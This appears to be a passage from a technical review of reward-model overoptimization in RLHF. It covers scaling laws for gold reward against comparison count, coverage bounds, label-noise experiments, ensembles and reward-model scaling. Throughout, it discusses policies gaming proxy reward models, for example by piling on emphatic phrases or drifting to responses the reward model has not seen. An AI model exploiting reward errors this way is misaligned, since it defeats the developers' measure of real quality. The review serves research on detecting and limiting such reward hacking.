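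The budget also assumes an optimizer that uses KL efficiently, which PPO doesn't. For 1,000 comparisons, the data term can't exceed log 2,001, or 7.6 nats, even if every response is relevant to every prompt. When Wolf and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 comparisons, gold reward under PPO turned negative only beyond about 200 nats. Reinforcement learning evidently changes a policy in many ways that increase KL without raising reward, so a developer who applied the 7.6-nat limit to PPO might stop training much too early.

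### The test on Qwen3 reward models

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues followed the 2022 design with newer and larger models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, supplied the gold reward. The proxies were Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that people had sent to Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. About a third of the prompts were on coding. The team paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt and trained proxies on anywhere from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

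They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and measured gold reward as the number of draws increased to 8,192, or about 8 nats. They defined the peak as the highest average on each curve.

They also repeated the measurement with exponential tilting. This method reweights the 8,192 responses by $e^{b\hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and a larger $b$ means stronger optimization. With unlimited samples, it would give the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

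For some runs, the team replaced the clean labels with noisy ones. The response with the higher gold reward then won with the Bradley-Terry probability instead of always winning, so most of the errors fell on pairs with similar gold rewards. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

They fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to each set of ten peaks, with $a$ and $b$ free. The table shows the share of variation that each fit explains (R²).

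| Proxy size | Clean labels, best-of-n | Clean labels, tilting | Noisy labels, best-of-n | Noisy labels, tilting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | 0.970 | not run | not run |

The abstract's range of 97–99% covers only the clean-label runs, but the law still fits clearly better than the faster-growing alternatives. For the smallest proxy with clean labels and best-of-n, a fit proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, $\sqrt{M}$, explains 80% of the variation, and a straight line in $M$ explains 57%. Peak gold reward does not grow like either of these powers of $M$ over this range.

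R² measures how closely the law matches the shape of a curve. Two proxies can both follow the law closely while one reaches a much higher peak, so these fits don't show that size is unimportant, and the noisy-label fits don't show that noise does little harm. Other experiments address more directly how many clean labels a noisy one is worth.

The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. For the 0.6-billion proxy, a plain logarithm fits about as well. With clean labels its R² is 0.990, against 0.992 for the square-root version, and with noisy labels its R² is slightly higher. Statistical tests don't separate the two functions at that size, but they favour the square root for both larger proxies with clean labels. The functions are hard to tell apart because, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\sqrt{\log M}$ departs from a straight line in $\log M$ by at most 4% of its total rise.

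The choice between the two laws makes a modest difference for planning. Under the square-root law, a tenfold increase to 3 million comparisons would add 30% of the rise already seen between 600 and 300,000, compared with 37% under the plain logarithm. Both extrapolations assume that nothing else changes.

### What another doubling adds

Over the whole experiment, a five-hundredfold increase in comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 2.53 to 3.55. The table breaks this into doublings.

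| Comparisons | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | Added by one doubling | As a share of the rise from 600 to 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.53 | 0.13 | 13% |
| 6,000 | 2.95 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 60,000 | 3.32 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 300,000 | 3.55 | 0.10 | 9% |

Under the fitted law, one more doubling from 300,000 comparisons would increase the peak gain in gold reward by $9.4\% \times (1-g)$, where $g$ is the peak gain at 600 comparisons divided by the peak gain at 300,000. The increase is 9.4% if the proxy with 600 comparisons is useless ($g = 0$), and 4.7% if it already achieves half the gain at 300,000. The increase would be 2.7% (0.10 out of 3.55) only if the fitted intercept $a$ were zero. That would require $g = 0.71$, which would be remarkably high for 600 comparisons.

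The gain from each doubling therefore shrinks rather slowly, but the gain per comparison, which matters to a developer who pays by the label, shrinks fast. The first doubling requires 600 new comparisons and the last requires 300,000, for a smaller gain, so the average new comparison in the last doubling adds about 1/700 as much as in the first.

### Prompts and training steps also increased

The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest covers a thousand. Any benefit from more varied prompts therefore appears as a benefit from more comparisons. A logarithmic fit with a free intercept cannot separate the two effects, because the number of comparisons $M$ is always 300 times the number of prompts and their logarithms differ by a constant.

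Most real datasets have only one or a few pairs per prompt. If a reward model learns more from a pair on a new prompt than from the three-hundredth pair on an old one, then 300,000 comparisons spread over 300,000 prompts would help more than these results suggest. Wolf and colleagues found that repeated prompts did little harm, but their datasets were much smaller and didn't have hundreds of pairs per prompt.

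Training length is a second and possibly more serious complication. Each proxy made a single pass over its data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy with 600 comparisons took one training step and the proxy with 300,000 took 500. All of them started with a newly initialized output layer and trained at the same constant learning rate, so the lowest points on the curve may partly reflect models that had barely begun to train. Gao and colleagues found that extra passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't help, which makes this less worrying in general, but one step is an extreme case. Training the proxies with the fewest comparisons for several passes would settle the question. If their points on the curve rose, the curve would be flatter and comparisons would look less valuable.

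The ten points in each fit aren't independent either. The prompts came in a fixed order, so a run on a small dataset repeats the first part of a run on a larger one, and a chance event early in training affects all the later points. This tends to make the curve look smoother than ten independent runs would.

### No term for size, and none for new responses

The theorem has no term for the number of parameters. It caps what any method can extract from $M$ comparisons, so a larger reward model can move a developer towards the cap but can't raise it. In the previous section's experiments, larger reward models kept producing higher peaks on the same data, which suggests that ordinary reward models are well below the cap. So we can't use the law alone to rank a bigger reward model against more comparisons.

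There is a deeper mismatch between the theorem and its test. In the theorem's model, a policy can gain only by choosing responses that appeared in a comparison. In the experiment, all 128 prompts were new and the responses were freshly sampled, so a response could have appeared in training only by coincidence. Taken literally, the theorem implies a gain of about zero. The experiment still produced gains because a reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones, which the theorem's assumption of independent rewards rules out.

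*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a partial fix, using a closely related model. It groups outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. If each "response" in Aouad's model is treated as a cluster of similar responses, then $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ clusters, and a new response can belong to a cluster that the comparisons covered. Marklund and colleagues don't expect real rewards to divide this neatly.

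Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts, which suggests one way reward-model size could matter. The bound depends on $p$ and $M$ only through their product $pM$, so a reward model that generalized to twice as many prompts would improve the bound as much as doubling the number of comparisons. However, the theorem treats $p$ as a property of the prompts, and no one has measured it for reward models of different sizes.

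The assumption of normally distributed rewards seems less of a problem. The team found that gold rewards were skewed towards low scores for all four test prompts it examined, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt. A thinner upper tail should make the gains level off sooner than the theory predicts, but the law still fitted the averages well.

The study also trained no policy and used no human labels. Tilting only reweights responses that the starting policy had already written, so it can't find the strange, improbable outputs that reinforcement learning finds. The preprint is only weeks old, and other teams have had little time to check it. It lists human preferences and policy training among the next things to test.

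### Coverage as an alternative to counting

Other theorists have approached overoptimization by asking how well the comparisons cover the responses that an optimized policy produces. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

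which is the formula for KL divergence without the logarithm. For a suitably cautious algorithm, the number of comparisons needed to match a given target policy grows with that policy's $C$.

For best-of-n, the ranking argument that gave the KL formula also gives the coefficient:

$$C = \int_0^1 \left(nu^{n-1}\right)^2 du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}.$$

If the required comparisons grow in proportion to $C$, they also grow in proportion to $n$, and the KL divergence that $M$ comparisons can support grows like $\log M$. Two different arguments therefore give the same rule for the budget, which is some reason to trust it beyond the simple selection model.

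Aouad's $\sqrt{\log M}$ law is consistent with coverage theory, even though extra comparisons can seem far more useful under the latter. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier guarantee, for a restricted class of policies, in which the shortfall from a fixed target policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, so four times the comparisons would halve it. Aouad's law instead describes the gain when the target becomes more ambitious as data accumulates, and each step up in ambition requires exponentially better coverage.

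Huang and colleagues identify a problem with any budget stated in KL. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are a response that the starting policy would give once in a hundred million tries. That response is now a million times more probable, which adds only about 0.14 nats to the KL divergence but 10,000 to the coverage coefficient. A policy can stay well within a budget of $\log(pM)$ and still rely on responses about which the comparisons provide almost no information. Huang and colleagues therefore replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which is sensitive to such large ratios, and prove that the resulting algorithm resists overoptimization.

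They argue more broadly that much overoptimization comes from using comparisons badly rather than from having too few. An experiment by Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, supports this. They kept the reward model and its labels unchanged and subtracted a penalty from the score of any response that looked unlike the policy's typical output. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the peak accuracy of best-of-n rose from 79.3% to 82.6%. At 512 draws, where ordinary best-of-n had fallen to 71.5%, the penalized version still reached 81.1%. On two other benchmarks, the penalty alone beat the combination of penalty and reward model, so the reward model may have been a poor guide there. Still, the GSM8K peak rose without any new comparisons, so a developer should probably try this kind of correction before paying to double the number of comparisons again.

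Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, show that the reward model's average error under the optimized policy is at most its root-mean-square error on the training distribution multiplied by an amplification factor. If the prompts are distributed as in training, that factor is $\sqrt{C}$, which is about 22 for best-of-n with 1,000 draws. An error of 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 then gives a bound of 1.1, which guarantees nothing. The bound is a worst case, but it shows that new comparisons can help either by reducing the error where the reward model already has data or by coming from responses closer to those of the optimized policy, which reduces the amplification. The second route is consistent with the gains that Wolf and colleagues got from collecting comparisons in rounds. Tang and colleagues derive no rule for how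 many comparisons to buy.

The most pessimistic result is for unlimited optimization. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy must contain about the true reward if a highly capable agent is to maximize it without disaster. Their lower bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and the second is one divided by the chance that the agent could bring about any given outcome. A binary label carries at most one bit, so this is also a lower bound on the number of comparisons. For example, with invented values of 0.5 for the safety threshold, 0.01 for the value under an arbitrary objective and one in a million for the chance of attaining any particular outcome, the bound is about 2.3 million comparisons. They also prove that with any amount of information, however small, some proxy will beat the starting point if it is optimized to some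 limited degree, but they don't say what degree. The rule $K \sim \log(pM)$ is an attempt to estimate that degree for language models.

### Some comparisons teach more than others

A law in $M$ treats all comparisons as equal. In simulations with a known true reward, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing pairs for a given budget. Choosing pairs that were informative about the optimal policy was the most efficient way to learn the reward. Drawing both responses from the starting policy worked poorly, and the results hardly improved as the budget grew. Aouad and colleagues drew their responses from the starting policy, as most developers do, so a better choice of pairs might give a higher or steeper curve.

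*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) quantifies the benefit of choosing pairs well. Each comparison is between the best of $N$ responses and either a random one or the worst. With $N = 16$, 2,048 comparisons gave the same held-out accuracy as 8,192 with $N = 2$, a fourfold saving in comparisons, although the larger $N$ required twice as many generated responses in total. The saving might disappear with human labellers, because finding the best of sixteen responses takes much more work than judging one pair. The experiment measured only accuracy, not peak gold reward.

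## Experiments that add random label errors

Nearly all the comparisons in the last two sections had correct labels. To estimate what more accurate labels are worth, experimenters corrupt a known share of the labels and measure how much worse the results get. The simplest method is a random flip, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses in each pair with a fixed probability ε.

### How many noisy labels match a clean one

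Write a label as +1 if it favours the first response in a pair and −1 if it favours the second. For some kind of pair, suppose clean labels average $m$, a small number because the responses are close in quality. A flip reverses the sign with probability ε, so noisy labels average

$$(1-\varepsilon)m + \varepsilon(-m) = (1-2\varepsilon)m.$$

The signal shrinks but the scatter doesn't. A label that is always +1 or −1 has a variance of one minus its squared average, which is close to 1 here with or without flips. The average of $M$ labels therefore has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{M}$ in both cases. For the noisy signal to stand out from its standard error as clearly as the clean one does, the developer needs

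$$M_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}}}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The last column of the table applies this to 46,000 comparisons, the size of the dataset in the main experiment below.

| Labels flipped | Remaining signal | Noisy labels per clean label | Clean labels that 46,000 noisy ones replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 | 37,000 |
| 15% | 0.70 | 2.0 | 23,000 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 4.0 | 11,500 |
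| 30% | 0.40 | 6.3 | 7,400 |
| 35% | 0.30 | 11 | 4,100 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 | 1,800 |

The same improvement in accuracy reduces the number of labels needed by a larger factor when the labels are worse. Cutting the error rate from 35% to 25% divides that number by 2.8, whereas going from 15% to 5% divides it by 1.7.

For pairs with a clear winner, the rule is too generous to noisy labels. If clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the better response wins with probability $p$, a flip changes that probability to $P = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$. The number of noisy labels that provide as much information about the lead as one clean label is then

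$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\cdot\frac{P(1-P)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The second fraction equals 1 for evenly matched responses and is larger for all others. With 25% errors, the total is 4 for evenly matched responses and about 8 when one response has a two-point lead.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, reach the same dependence on ε for DPO and related losses. They assume that a model's internal representations of two kinds of prompt cluster around two directions, with a number γ measuring how tight the clusters are. Their theorem keeps the share of wrongly ranked new pairs near zero as long as

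$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - c\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}$$

for some constant $c$. Solving for $M$ shows that $M/\log M$ must grow like $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. This is the amount of data that their guarantee needs, and a model might manage with less. Tight clusters also reduce the requirement, so some preferences are much easier to learn from bad labels than others.

The rule expresses the effect of noise as lost comparisons, and losing comparisons may lower reward only slightly. If 25% noise makes 46,000 comparisons only as useful as 11,500 clean ones, the effective dataset is two doublings smaller. Under the square-root-of-log law from the last section, two doublings account for about a fifth of the rise in peak gold reward between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. This estimate assumes that noise only shrinks the effective dataset.

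The rule also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that real errors cluster on complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose half the labels are perfect and the other half are coin tosses. The average error rate is 25%, and the rule's factor of four applies if nobody can tell the halves apart. A developer who could identify and discard the coin tosses would need only twice as many labels. But if the coin tosses cover a subject that the other half never touches, the reward model learns nothing about that subject, however many labels it is trained on. On pairs where labellers are wrong more than half the time, the labels push the model towards the wrong preference.

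### Gold reward with a quarter of the labels wrong

Coste and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence on gold reward. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a project that simulates human feedback. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. They trained proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters for five passes over the data, with either clean labels or 25% of labels flipped. They then optimized against these proxies using best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws (8.4 nats) or 3,000 steps of PPO.

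With clean labels, the team had difficulty observing overoptimization under best-of-n within 8.4 nats. Flipping 25% of the labels made it visible, so they used noisy labels when they repeated Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments. Random errors therefore seem to bring the peak closer to the starting policy.

The paper reports gold scores mostly in charts, but its text allows a rough bound on how much reward a single 44-million-parameter proxy lost to label errors. Under best-of-n, ensembles of five proxies raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. If the errors didn't improve the ensemble's own score, the single proxy's final score with noisy labels was at most about 74% (1.30/1.75) of its score with clean ones.

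A loss of at least a quarter is larger than the data-shrinkage arithmetic might suggest, but it is measured at 12,500 draws and so includes any decline after the peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would lose less. The percentage also depends on where the gold score's zero lies.

More comparisons and larger reward models still helped when labels were noisy. With 25% of labels flipped, Coste and colleagues increased each in turn, and gold reward followed trends similar to those found in 2022. (Under PPO, they trained against the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies for 6,000 steps instead of 3,000, because the policy improved more slowly against them.) They also ran both sweeps with clean labels, but used the results to show that ensembles help with or without noise, and didn't measure whether the damage from noise changes with proxy size.

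These data sweeps could also test the rule. If the only effect of 25% noise is to divide the effective number of comparisons by four, a noisy dataset should perform as well as a clean one a quarter of its size. For example, 46,000 noisy comparisons should match 11,500 clean ones at every level of optimization. If the noisy datasets do worse than that, wrong labels do extra harm. Coste and colleagues don't make this comparison.

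Lower error rates matter too, since a labeller who is wrong a quarter of the time is rather poor. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 15% error rate. An 8-billion-parameter gold model labelled 30,000 comparisons for a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, and a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against that proxy. Every method tested ended with lower gold reward than it had with clean labels. The paper's own method, which discourages the policy from choosing words that would be very improbable in the reward model's training data, also lost reward but still did best. By the rule, 15% noise makes 30,000 comparisons worth about 15,000 clean ones. The paper shows the loss only as training curves for one proxy size, so it confirms that noise lowers gold reward but gives little evidence of how large the loss is.

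### Ensembles and cleaner labels

An ensemble can make up for some of the damage from label errors, but it doesn't correct them. The five proxies in each ensemble trained on the same comparisons, including the mislabeled ones, and differed only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the mean that grew with the disagreement among them.

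With clean labels, neither the plain mean nor the two cautious methods overoptimized under best-of-n. With 25% of labels flipped, the plain mean overoptimized, but the cautious methods still didn't. Under PPO, a single proxy trained on noisy labels needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that penalty substantially reduced gold reward. The cautious ensembles needed a penalty of only 0.01, and they kept their advantage when the share of flipped labels rose to 35%.

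The 75% gain from ensembles therefore does not measure the value of clean labels. Measuring that requires testing the same method, either a single proxy or the same ensemble, at two noise levels. Comparing a single proxy trained on noisy labels with an ensemble trained on clean ones would attribute the ensemble's effect to the labels. Because an ensemble gained more when the labels were worse, a developer who already uses one would lose some of the benefit of buying cleaner labels.

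### Held-out accuracy changes much less

Another experiment seems to show that random errors hardly matter. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets, then trained reward models on the altered data, starting from language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels were wrong. The table gives the share of peak held-out accuracy that each reward model kept when 30% of labels were flipped.

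| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" is too strong for some of these results, partly because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of that leaves it at 66.5%, which loses about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 78.9% leaves it at about 55%, which loses about three quarters of that advantage.

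The losses are also roughly what the rule predicts. Flipping 30% of the labels divides the effective number of comparisons by 6.25, or 2.6 doublings. On SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4–4.7%, depending on the model, so losing 2.6 doublings should lower it by about 6–12%. The four models lost between 5.6% and 15.1%. The match is loose, but it suggests that noise lowers accuracy so little mainly because accuracy doesn't depend much on the number of comparisons.

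These datasets already contained label errors before the experiments added more. If the original errors leave a share $1-2a$ of the signal and independent random flips leave $1-2\varepsilon$, together they leave $(1-2a)(1-2\varepsilon)$. The added flips therefore multiply the number of comparisons needed by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, whatever the original error rate $a$ was.

Flipping labels changed the reward models' confidence much more than their accuracy. As the share of flipped labels rose, the probability that the models gave to the better response moved towards 50%. The pairwise logistic loss makes this unavoidable. If 30% of labels are wrong, even a clearly better response is labelled the winner only 70% of the time, so a well-fitted model should never assign a probability above 70%. In one case, noise made the confidence more realistic. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping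 30% of labels reduced the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate on a separate benchmark from 0.183 to 0.086.

### Why accuracy can survive when gold reward falls

One reason is that accuracy is a forgiving measure. Suppose that gold reward and the proxy's errors are both normally distributed and independent, and let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward. The proxy then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

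$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

and best-of-n achieves a share ρ of the gain that a perfect reward model would give. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to ρ = 0.71. If noise lowers accuracy to 71%, ρ falls to 0.62. The reward model has kept 95% of its accuracy but only 88% of its gold gain.

Independent noise of this kind lowers the curve but can't make it turn downward. Flipped labels could also make the decline start earlier by enlarging the proxy's errors on unfamiliar responses. Suppose that emphatic phrases add nothing to quality, but a reward model trained on clean labels wrongly gives 0.1 points for each. Flipping 25% of the labels doubles the typical size of such an error relative to the real signal, so the noisy model might give 0.2. Ordinary responses differ by a phrase or two, and 0.2 points will rarely change which one wins. A policy that learns to write ten such phrases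 gets two unearned points instead of one, and its gold reward falls once the phrases begin to annoy readers.

The loss of confidence doesn't explain why Coste and colleagues saw more overoptimization with noisy labels under best-of-n, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, halving every score has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which should make the policy more cautious. A developer could then lower the penalty to compensate. In the PPO experiments, the best penalty for the plain-mean ensemble instead rose from 0.01 with clean labels to 0.1 with noisy ones, and it stayed at 0.01 for the other methods.

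Disagreement within the ensembles fits the idea of growing errors better. With 25% of labels flipped, the variance among the five proxies' scores started much higher than with clean labels, and it grew about 2.5 times while PPO optimized their mean. With clean labels it grew by almost three times, but from a small base. Noise seems to enlarge the errors everywhere, and optimization then multiplies them by much the same factor in both cases. (Disagreement can reveal only errors that the proxies don't share. Five models that learned the same mistake would agree about it.)

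Dai and colleagues directly compared the proxy's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses. They called a response supported if none of its words was too improbable under a model of the reward training data. In one run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs containing supported responses, about the same as on its test set, but on only 58% of pairs containing unsupported ones. Two repeats gave 72% against 62% and 75% against 59%. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so test-set accuracy became a worse guide to the proxy's accuracy on the responses being optimized.

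Those proxies were trained on clean labels, so the result shows that held-out accuracy can miss the errors that matter, but not that flipped labels make those errors worse. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy without optimizing a policy, and Coste and colleagues, who did optimize policies, give their reward models' accuracy only as a range of 60–75%. Settling the question would require an experiment that raises the share of flipped labels in steps and measures both gold reward and accuracy on both kinds of response for the same proxies.

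A smaller observation is consistent with this. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on the same clean labels, and only the one with the highest held-out loss didn't overoptimize.

### Whether larger models tolerate or memorize wrong labels

A larger reward model could handle label errors better or worse than a smaller one. It starts with better representations of language, so it may already separate good responses from bad ones well, in which case a few wrong labels won't move the boundary between them. But it also has more capacity to memorize individual pairs, including mislabeled ones.

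Pan and colleagues argue that standard training leads to memorization. They split the expected loss on an example with error probability $q$ into $(1-q)$ times the loss on the true label plus $q$ times the loss on a wrong one, so reducing the total means partly fitting the errors. The split is correct, but it doesn't by itself imply memorization. When $q$ is below one half, the scores that minimize the expected loss still favor the better response, but by a smaller margin than with clean labels. To memorize a flipped pair, a model must score the worse response higher on that pair, which requires spare capacity and usually several passes over the data.

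The results conflict on which effect is stronger. In the table from Shen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the two smaller models on all four datasets, and the difference was large on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF. This pattern looks like memorization. But the chat version of Llama 2, which is the same size, kept 92.7% of its accuracy on HH-RLHF, compared with 78.9% for the base model. The chat model had already trained on part of HH-RLHF, which may explain that result but not its advantage on SafeRLHF. The three base models also come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

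Im and Li found the opposite effect of size. They trained Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters with DPO, IPO and SLiC on statements about how an AI system might behave, such as whether it would want to remove safety precautions. They flipped up to half of the labels and averaged accuracy over ten runs. On both behaviours they tested, the 3-billion-parameter model was the least robust to flipped labels and an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model was the most robust.

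Their explanation is the first of the two possibilities. Before training, they measured the distance between a model's average representations of the two kinds of statement. For the safety behaviour, the distance was 3.3 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 5.1 for the 8-billion base model and 7.2 for its instruction-tuned version, which matches the order of their robustness. For the other behaviour, the distances were 10.3, 18.3 and 19.5, and the two larger models differed little. If separation is what matters, size helps only as far as it improves the starting model's representations, and instruction tuning can achieve some of the same improvement without extra parameters.

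The statements in that experiment are short and the two sides are easy to tell apart, which makes label errors easier to tolerate. Judging two long answers to an open question is harder, so the reward models that Shen and colleagues trained on such data may have had to rely more on memorized pairs. Both studies measured accuracy, so neither shows how model size and label noise interact to affect peak gold reward.

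The ensemble results give indirect evidence about gold reward. With 25% of labels flipped, Coste and colleagues compared best-of-n under the disagreement-penalized ensemble with best-of-n under its individual members. The ensemble's answer had the higher gold score on 61% of prompts for proxies with 7 million parameters, 58% for 44 million and 74% for 1.3 billion. The largest single proxies therefore had the most to gain from being combined, perhaps because five passes over noisy data led each to memorize wrong labels differently. But they report no win rates for the largest proxies with clean labels, where the ensemble might have had the same advantage. With PPO, the win rate did not rise between the two larger sizes and was 63% for both.

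A reward model has much less opportunity to memorize the data in a single pass. Aouad and colleagues used one pass in their noisy runs, but the label errors fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong label does the least harm.

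## How accuracy on human labels grows with model size and data

In most of the experiments so far, a gold model supplied the labels. Two studies varied both reward-model size and the number of comparisons using labels from people. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries of Reddit posts, and Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used conversations between crowdworkers and an assistant. Both studies measured held-out accuracy rather than peak reward, and their results differ on whether size or data improves accuracy more.

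### Two exchange rates

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. Doubling model size therefore raised accuracy about as much as 1.6 doublings of the data.

Bai and colleagues also trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn of a conversation, which produced about 96,000 comparisons for this part of the study. For reward models trained only on this helpfulness data, the team fitted

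$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{N}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{M}{80{,}000},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $M$ the number of comparisons. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but the base cancels out of the exchange rate. One doubling of the data was worth 0.015/0.007, or about 2.1, doublings of the model.

| | Summaries (Stiennon) | Dialogue (Bai) |
|---|---|---|
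| Reward-model sizes | 160 million to 13 billion | 13 million to 52 billion |
| Comparisons | 8,000 to 64,000 | up to about 96,000 |
| Doubling the model is worth | 3.1 times the data | 1.4 times the data |
| Doubling the data is worth | 1.5 times the parameters | 4.4 times the parameters |

For a developer with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and 32,000 comparisons, buying 32,000 more would add as much accuracy as moving to a 2-billion-parameter model, based on the summarization figures. Based on the dialogue figures, it would add as much as moving to a 5.7-billion-parameter model.

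If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, doubling the data in the dialogue study adds 1.0 point of accuracy and doubling the model size adds 0.5. The corresponding gains in the other study are 1.1 and 1.8 points, so the results differ almost entirely in the effect of model size. If the logarithm is base ten, both dialogue gains are less than half as large, and the results also differ in the effect of data.

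The two studies also count data somewhat differently. Bai and colleagues estimated the effect of data from the accuracy curve during a single pass of training, and a typical conversation contributed about four comparisons with overlapping text. Neither difference seems likely to produce a reversal of this size.

### Looking for the cause of the reversal

Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of test pairs, whereas Stiennon and colleagues agreed with their labellers 77% of the time. Random label errors could explain that gap, but they shouldn't change the exchange rate between model size and data in a logarithmic fit. Errors in the training data divide the effective number of comparisons by a constant, which lowers $\log M$ by a fixed amount and doesn't change the slope. Errors in the test data at a rate ε multiply every gain in accuracy by 1 − 2ε,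 whether it comes from size or from data. Noise could still matter if larger models memorized more of the wrong labels, but that is unlikely here because Bai and colleagues made only one pass over the data.

The training recipes also differed. Bai and colleagues trained their reward models on comparisons they had built from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before using any crowdworker labels. I expect this made the crowdworker comparisons less valuable, so it wouldn't explain why data counts for relatively more in their study.

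They also applied the same models and recipe to the summarization data from Stiennon and colleagues, and the smooth trend disappeared. Behaviour changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion, and the team gave up on a simple formula. Since the models and recipe were unchanged, at least part of the difference comes from the comparisons.

The gain of 1.8 points per doubling of model size may therefore not be constant. Stiennon and colleagues tested models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, a range that includes the whole jump. That range spans 6.3 doublings, or about 11 points at 1.8 points each. If the jump accounted for 6 of those points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rest would amount to about 0.9 points per doubling. Doubling the model would then improve accuracy only as much as 0.8 doublings of data, and the summarization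 study would also favour data. A developer who already has a 10-billion-parameter reward model is past the jump and shouldn't count on another 1.8 points from doubling it.

Bai and colleagues guess that the jump is related to the size of the model that wrote the summaries, about 6 billion parameters, but nobody has tested this. A reward model much smaller than the one that wrote the summaries might miss the differences between two fairly good ones. If so, the reward models in the dialogue study may have been too small to show a similar jump, because the largest had 52 billion parameters, the same as the models that wrote nearly all the replies.

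Another possible explanation is that a larger model helps more on some tasks than on others. A good summary has to be faithful to the post, and checking that takes reading comprehension. Stiennon and colleagues took correct summaries and swapped the roles of the people in them. Their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time, and their 6.7-billion-parameter one did so 97.2% of the time. Labellers also made small edits that improved a summary. The two models scored the edited version higher 79.4% and 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. Accuracy on the two tests rose by 1.8 and 1.4 points per doubling of model size. Choosing the more helpful of two chatty replies depends more on taste, and a larger model may have less of an advantage there.

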